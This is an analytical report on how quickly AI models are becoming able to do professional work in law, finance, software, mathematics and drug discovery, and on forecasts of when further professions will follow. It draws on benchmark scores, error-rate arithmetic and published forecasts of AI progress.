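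No single model release had opened finance by November 2026, but it was about as open as legal research. Gemini 4 Argon met every requirement on 55.8% of the version 2 questions, and the best agent on Vals AI's Legal Research Bench fully answered 56.3%. The tests and graders differ, so the near match is partly a coincidence. Still, it is hard to see why one field should count as open since 2023 and the other as closed. Bustamante's dates make more sense as a record of where startups had found paying customers.

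### Drug discovery

Drug discovery has changed the least of the fields on Bustamante's list. A candidate drug has to go through trials in people, first for safety and dose, then for signs of benefit, and then for benefit in large groups. These trials usually take years, so a drug designed with a 2026 model could not have reached patients through the normal process by December.

Progress has come in the work before those trials, much of it from specialized systems. A 2025 paper in *Nature Medicine* reports a trial of rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 milliliters on the highest dose and fell by 20 on a placebo. The trial had only 71 patients and was mainly about safety, so the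 result is promising but not conclusive.

Most drug candidates that enter human trials fail, whoever designed them. A better model could improve those odds by choosing better molecules, but nobody will know by how much until many of them have finished the trials. Faster discovery also shortens only part of the process: if finding a candidate takes four years of a twelve-year program, an AI that did it overnight would cut the total by a third. Bustamante's verdict still holds if the standard is a finished drug, but not if it is a list of molecules worth testing, since drug companies were paying for AI's help with that before he wrote.

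### One release across several kinds of work

Vals AI tests the same models in several fields, so its Vals Index is a direct check on the claim that each release opens one more profession. The table shows the index's November 21 scores for OpenAI's two Astra models.

| Work tested | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial research (Finance Agent v2.1) | 60.4% | 60.7% |
| Building financial models in Excel | 72.7% | 76.0% |
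| Working on a computer's command line | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Building whole applications | 77.5% | 78.6% |
| Moving software to another programming language | 78.0% | 83.6% |
| Legal research | 39.4% | 42.8% |
| Harvey's complete legal assignments | 7.1% | 16.3% |
| Corporate tax questions | 20.7% | 21.8% |

The share of finished legal assignments more than doubled, while no other score rose by more than 6 points. That seems to fit the claim that new models open professions in steps, but Harvey's all-pass grading magnifies a moderate gain. The share of credit missed on translating software between programming languages fell by a quarter, which might also have looked dramatic under Harvey's grading. The gains were still uneven. Scores in financial research and tax barely changed by any measure, and OpenAI had made law a research priority.

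Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index overall and scores highest of the leading models on financial research, yet it completes only 5.0% of the legal assignments. Someone who followed only Anthropic's models could conclude that finance was opening well ahead of complex legal work, while someone who followed only OpenAI's might conclude that law was gaining fastest.

### Why the fields might differ

Four features could explain why AI reached unsupervised work sooner in some fields. The table gives a rough placement of each field.

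| Field | Can software check the result? | Cost of an error | Practice material for training | Other people and private files |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | Fully, once the proof is in Lean | Low, if a checker catches it | Almost unlimited | Neither needed |
| Software | Partly, through automated tests | Often low, because changes are reversible | Plentiful | Private code and human reviewers |
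| Finance | Figures yes, judgments no | High | Many public filings | Private company data, clients |
| Law | Citations and figures yes, arguments mostly no | High, and often hard to undo | Public law, but few confidential work products | Client files, opponents, courts |
| Drug discovery | Very little | Very high | Slow and expensive to produce | Laboratories, patients, regulators |

Automatic checking matters partly because it makes a model useful even when most of its attempts fail. If a model finds a valid proof once in 1,000 independent attempts, 3,000 attempts give a 95% chance of at least one valid proof, and Lean can identify it. If a model completes 15% of legal assignments, five independent drafts of one memo would have a 56% chance of including a complete one, but a partner would have to read all five, and the underlying documents, to find it. Real drafts would also tend to share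 the same mistakes, so the chance would be lower.

A checker can also be used to train models. Developers can have a model write code, run the tests and reward whatever passes, without a person judging the work. For law, Harvey had to build assignments and rubrics before it could train Tenet. That worked, so this kind of training is possible in law, but each new type of assignment needs a rubric that lawyers trust. The gains from practice can also be narrow. Kaliaperumal notes that Claude Opus 5 nearly quadrupled the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar puzzles, but only tied with its rivals on Witness, a separate puzzle test.

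People can skip more checking when errors do less harm. Programmers can undo a commit, which is why a company could let a third of its pull requests through without human review. A lawyer can withdraw a brief, but the judge has already seen the false citation. A buyer who missed the license clause in the Crestview deal can't return to its position before closing. Contract drafts for internal use are therefore a better early use of AI than final advice on a deal.

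Private files also slow the use of AI in software development. Interconnects points out that models are much easier to use when building from scratch than when changing a company's existing code, which has its own standards and history. Legal work nearly always resembles changing existing code, because the answer depends on the client's contracts and past dealings.

These features fit the broad order, with mathematics and software ahead of finance and law, and drug discovery last. But with only five fields and features that tend to occur together, the comparison can't show which feature matters most, and people who already know the results can easily choose features that fit. Financial modeling is a counterexample to the simplest version of this explanation. It has numerical answers that software can check, yet it is the category where models score lowest on Finance Agent, because a small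 early error makes everything after it wrong.

Law is harder to explain by the four features. Bustamante says it opened in 2023, before coding, even though coding has the advantage on all four. This is probably because the early legal products sold drafts and search results to lawyers who would check them anyway. Software didn't need to be able to verify the arguments, and a bad draft did little harm because the lawyer could discard it. The four features matter much more when nobody checks the output.

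They should also matter within law. Reconciling figures, finding every clause of a given type and confirming that a cited case exists are closer to software, because a developer can test the answers and train on them. Legora's tie-out, on which GPT-6 Astra gained nearly 40%, is one such task. Deciding how much risk a client should accept is closer to the parts of finance that nobody can grade automatically. A release that transforms one kind of task may leave the other almost unchanged.

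## Forecasting which profession comes next and when

Forecasting when AI will open a profession requires estimating how fast AI is improving and how good its work must be before the profession will use it. The legal scores are detailed enough to show how uncertain both estimates are.

### A worked forecast for legal assignments

In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's leaderboard, meeting 96.3% of criteria and completing 27.1% of Harvey's assignments. That completion rate roughly matches what a model would achieve if completing each assignment meant meeting 35 independent criteria. If law firms would hand over such assignments once a model completed 80% of them, the model would have to meet about 99.4% of criteria (p^35 = 0.8 gives p = 0.9936). The share of criteria missed would have to fall from 3.7% to about 0.64%, which takes roughly 2.5 halvings.

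How long that takes depends on which measured pace of improvement is used. In the MIT ratings of short text tasks, the failure rate halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years. On BigLaw Bench, Harvey's older test, the share of missed credit fell by 56% in 13 months, or by half every 11 months. On Artificial Analysis' test, the share of criteria missed fell from 9.4% to 6.2% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, in about two and a half months, or by half about every four months. The table applies each pace to three possible standards.

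| Assignments completed | Criteria the model must meet | Halvings needed | At the MIT pace | At the BigLaw Bench pace | At the Astra pace |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 98.0% | 0.9 | 2–2.5 years | 10 months | 4 months |
| 80% | 99.4% | 2.5 | 5.5–7 years | 2.3 years | 11 months |
| 98% | 99.94% | 6.0 | 13–17 years | 5.5 years | 2 years |

For the 80% standard alone, the dates run from autumn 2027 to late 2033.

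The MIT pace comes from short written answers by models no newer than August 2025. Mertens and colleagues calculate the time needed to halve the error rate at the midpoint of their curves, where models still failed between about a quarter and two-fifths of the time. A model that gains 0.41 in log-odds every year, as theirs did, halves its error rate faster once errors are rare. At an error rate near 4%, halving would take about 1.7 years, which shortens the 80% forecast to about 4.4 years.

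The Astra pace is based on two releases from one company, which had made law a priority and was partly catching up with Anthropic. Applying the same method to Anthropic's releases would give no date, because Claude Fable 5.2 completed fewer assignments in November than Fable 5 had in July, though on a newer version of the test. The BigLaw Bench pace covers a longer period and is probably the most sensible of the three, but it comes from short assignments, and Harvey changed the test partway through.

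The 35 criteria are also a simplification. In the earlier example of a test whose tasks are half easy and half hard, a model that starts at 96.3% must halve its error rate about 3.1 times to complete 80% of tasks, because most of its remaining errors are in the hard half. At the BigLaw Bench pace, that adds seven months.

The same arithmetic gives a rough way to order kinds of work. The error rate a task can tolerate on each requirement is inversely proportional to the number of requirements. An assignment with five independent requirements needs a 95.6% success rate on each to have an 80% chance of meeting them all, and the best models already exceed that rate on Harvey's criteria. An assignment with 35 requirements needs about one-seventh the error rate, which would take 2.8 halvings, or about two and a half years at the BigLaw Bench pace. A profession of short, separable tasks could therefore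 open years before one of long assignments, even if models were equally skilled at both.

### Nobody knows the standard

A model that completes 80% of assignments gets one memo in five wrong, and the partner can't tell which one without checking them all. A researcher wrote in a note for METR that some work needs a 98% success rate, referring to work where reliability is critical and results are hard to verify. A change-of-control memo fits that description well.

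According to the note, measuring 99% reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks of each length, with grading errors far below 1%. Harvey's private test has 120 tasks in total. A model that truly completed 95% of such tasks would fail about six, and one that completed 98% would fail two or three, so chance could easily hide the difference. Grading errors matter even more, because wrongly failing 1% of criteria could keep leaderboard scores below 80%, however satisfied lawyers were with the work.

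A junior lawyer's score on the same assignments would be a natural standard, but the leaderboards rank only AI systems. If juniors completed 30% of the assignments under this strict rule, the best model would already be close to their level. If they completed 90%, the model's failure rate would have to halve several times to match theirs.

Some standards don't depend on a model's score. A court expects a lawyer to read every case she cites whatever the model's error rate, so a forecast based on errors can show when drafting will change but not when that rule will.

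### The MIT projection to 2030

The MIT study gives the most explicit forecast for ordinary office work. Mertens and colleagues extend their trend and estimate that by 2030 frontier models will complete most text-based tasks to a standard a manager would find minimally acceptable with 88% to 97% success, depending on how long the task takes a person. The range is 85% to 96% for work as good as an average employee's and 78% to 91% for better work. They expect near-perfect success at the average employee's level by about 2035, with much more uncertainty.

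They also report that a different curve, the complementary log-log, gives similar figures. This check is useful because the projection relies on the top end of the curve, where they have little data.

Legal tasks were about a year of progress behind the average task in the ratings. If that gap lasted, the 2030 range for law would be roughly 83% to 96%. Text-based legal work would then be in much the same position as other office work, and the forecast would give no reason to expect an abrupt change in any one year. Mertens told Murray that the gradual change "gives us time".

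Thinking Aides objects that a "minimally sufficient" brief still needs checking, and it raises two smaller doubts about the study's data. The study recruited its raters through Prolific, a platform that markets itself to AI developers, so many raters may have guessed that AI wrote the answers. Also, GPT-4 chose which tasks to include, and its instructions told it to consider tools likely to appear within 12 to 24 months. Those instructions affect which tasks are in the sample but not the ratings, which are of answers that existing models wrote.

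A bigger problem with using the study to predict which profession comes next is that its success rates would have been misleading for software. The rate for computer and mathematical occupations was 55.6%, level with business and finance and below almost every other job family. Rates were higher for text tasks in repair, construction and healthcare support. A forecast based on these rates in 2025 would have ranked software among the last professions to open, just before programmers began handing most of their coding to agents. The models in the study could not run code or see a test fail, and those abilities made the difference in software. A ranking based on one-shot answers will place any field where tools matter that much too low.

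Mertens and colleagues call their projection an upper bound because it assumes a steady trend, and they expect limits on computing, hardware and algorithms to slow progress. Evidence from inside Anthropic now suggests that the trend has sped up.

### METR's estimate of faster progress

METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In its central measurement, quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a benchmark index grew at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range is wider, from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR attributes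 about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's own research, but says that figure is also very uncertain.

The MIT trend covers the spring of 2024 to the autumn of 2025, almost entirely within METR's slower baseline period. If progress on legal work had sped up by the same factor as Anthropic's index, the 4.4-year forecast would shrink to about 2.2 years. Using METR's range instead would give 1.5 to 3.4 years.

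That condition is far from certain. METR warns that the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. It adds that the estimate could be too low if automating more research speeds up progress. The public Anthropic model that does best on general measures completes only 5.0% of Harvey's assignments on Vals AI's leaderboard, so faster general progress doesn't have to appear in legal work.

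Outsiders can't check much of the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speedup would risk giving others a road map, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

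Whether progress looks like a jump or an acceleration can also depend on which models a forecaster can see. The AI blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The internal models rule this out because they continue to improve at the faster rate.

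Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that, on three of its four measures, the best fit was a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, followed by a trend two to three times faster than before. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. On the other three, a forecaster who treated the whole change as a jump would have expected progress to return to its old speed, while one who drew a single steep line through the jump would have expected too much progress.

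### Dates from the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

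The 2027 date comes from several methods. One extends the recent growth in models' research judgment in a straight line and gives July or September 2027. Another extends the speedup that AI company staff report in their own work and gives mid-2028. A third extends Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated and gives late 2027. A fourth runs the group's main model, keeps only the runs that match METR's estimate of current acceleration, and gives a median of February 2027. The results agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence, and all depend on trends that are only months old.

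The group has changed its dates a lot in a year. In its original scenario, published in April 2025, AI took over its own development in 2027. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* reported in January 2026 that a new version had moved autonomous coding into the 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shows that by April the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had brought his middle estimate for automated coding forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. Before the November update, even Kokotajlo, the most aggressive forecaster in the group, gave less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's report.

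These revisions are a reasonable response to new evidence, but they show how sensitive the method is. According to the METR note, one setting in the group's model, which controls how quickly growth in time horizons speeds up, can move the forecast for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

The group also had trouble setting the standard. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work. That measure is closer to what an employer cares about, though it relies partly on programmers' own estimates.

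Others who accept METR's findings are more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. All these dates depend on decisions by companies and governments. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him.

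If the group is right about white-collar work, AI will become able to do the work of all the professions within months of one another, so their order will hardly matter. Lawyers would still have duties to courts and clients, so they would adopt AI more slowly than its abilities grew.

### Forecasts that named a profession

In the best-known forecast of this kind, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, predicted in 2016 that within five years computers would read medical scans better than radiologists and the profession would no longer be needed. In a June 2026 interview quoted in Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (2026), an opinion article, he gave two reasons for being wrong. He hadn't expected cheaper readings to lead hospitals to do more scans, and he had based his idea of radiologists on a former student who only read scans and never talked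 to people.

Hinton was partly right about the task, since he says US regulators have approved about a hundred systems for interpreting scans. He was wrong to treat one task as the whole job and to assume demand would stay fixed. Forecasters could easily make the same mistake in law, where document review is a visible and testable part of the work. Cheaper review could lead clients to ask for reviews they used to skip.

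Predictions about programmers have also come early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks a dozen prominent predictions and had settled five by August 2026. Four had missed. Three of those were about jobs or everyday work: Hinton's, Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, and OpenAI's Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth was that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one correct prediction was about a test, a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. With only five cases, which the site picked for their prominence, the 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasts in general.

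Some of the missed predictions were only late. In 2026, AI was writing about 90% of proposed code changes at the company that ordered its developers to double their output. One unusual company doesn't vindicate the predictions, but it suggests they were off by about a year rather than a decade.

Published forecasts are most often about AI researchers. Besides the AI Futures dates, OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards an AI researcher model by March 2028. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) expect agents to move far ahead of people in some other theoretical fields, "probably in mathematics first", but give no date. Dates are easiest to justify for researchers and programmers, because AI companies know their work best, can train on it and can watch their own staff adopt the tools.

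### How forecasters have done

Most forecasts of AI test scores have underestimated the pace of progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated AI the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months.

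Todd reports that models improved faster than he forecast. In August 2025 he predicted that they would reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. They reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a coding test, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, and models scored 53% a year before that. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI's models produced a computer-checked proof for one of the prize problems, on the equations of fluid flow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which runs the prizes, said the problem had "apparently been settled" but has not finished evaluating the result, according to Gusev and Bernal Neira.

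Todd's forecasts were too slow partly because he couldn't tell in early 2025 whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he set them about halfway between the fast and slow trends. The faster trend continued. He had also misread low scores, since on a steady exponential trend a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%. The same reasoning applies to the share of legal assignments that models finish. Opus 4.6 finished only 4.2% in May, and a forecaster who expected that share to double every few months would have been closer to the truth than one who expected it to rise by a point or two.

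In February, Brendan Foody forecast that success rates on Mercor's agent test would be near 50% by the end of the year. This forecast also proved too low for the law tasks, though Mercor has since revised the test.

Forecasters did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected little effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been much. Most forecasters underestimated adoption, expecting AI to help with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the figure was 5.7%. Together with the failed job predictions, this suggests that in a given profession the scores will arrive sooner than most people think, and the changes in staffing later than the people building the models say.

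### Signs to watch before a profession opens

The criterion pass rate gives the earliest warning, because it rises while the all-pass rate is still close to zero. If each assignment has 35 independent criteria, a model that meets 80% of them would complete none of 120 assignments, and one that meets 90% would complete about three. Someone tracking only completed assignments would see little change, although the error rate had halved. After another halving, the model would complete about 20 assignments, and after one more, about 49. The warning comes one or two halvings ahead, or one to two years at the BigLaw Bench pace but only four to eight months at the Astra pace.

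The near-pass rate that Artificial Analysis now publishes should rise next, because memos with one or two misses become common well before flawless ones do.

Three general habits accounted for about a third of the criteria that GLM-5.1 missed before Harvey trained it. A developer can fix faults like those in one release, so a field is more likely to improve abruptly if most of its remaining errors have one or two causes. Developers' spending is another clue to which field will improve next. OpenAI, for example, had a dedicated legal team before its legal scores rose.

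None of these measures exists for most professions, so people in them have to run their own tests. Mollick, writing in One Useful Thing, recommends keeping an "impossibility list" of tasks that AI almost can do and retrying them whenever a new model comes out, because benchmarks can miss important thresholds. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had similar scores on many tests, but Claude was the only one of three leading models to understand a question about a name that a passage in *Hamlet* hints at without stating. One correct answer could be luck, so a useful list needs several examples of each task and several attempts at each example.

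Gusev and Bernal Neira similarly advise scientists to report failures along with the model and the date. A failed test shows what that model couldn't do on that day, and it becomes more informative when someone repeats it on later models. Their own experience shows how easily people can be late to notice what a model can do. They used groups of agents for research in five areas and got useful results, some of them from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been on sale for almost two months.

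They also found that checking the results took longer than producing them. They cite a survey of 637 scientists in which 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. A law firm could also track how much of the time it saves goes to checking. If partners spend just as long checking each draft even as the drafts improve, the firm will benefit little from better models until its partners trust them more.

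A law firm could build its list from old matters whose problems it already knows, and count what each new model misses instead of recording only pass or fail. If a model misses an average of four requirements per memo, and its errors are independent, about 2% of its memos will be complete. At two misses the figure is about 14%, at one it is 37%, and at half a miss it is 61%. A firm that sees the average fall from four to two over a year has grounds to expect it to reach one a year later, when roughly a third of the memos would be complete. Real errors cluster, so the actual shares will differ, but the firm will have a rate of improvement and a standard based on its own work.
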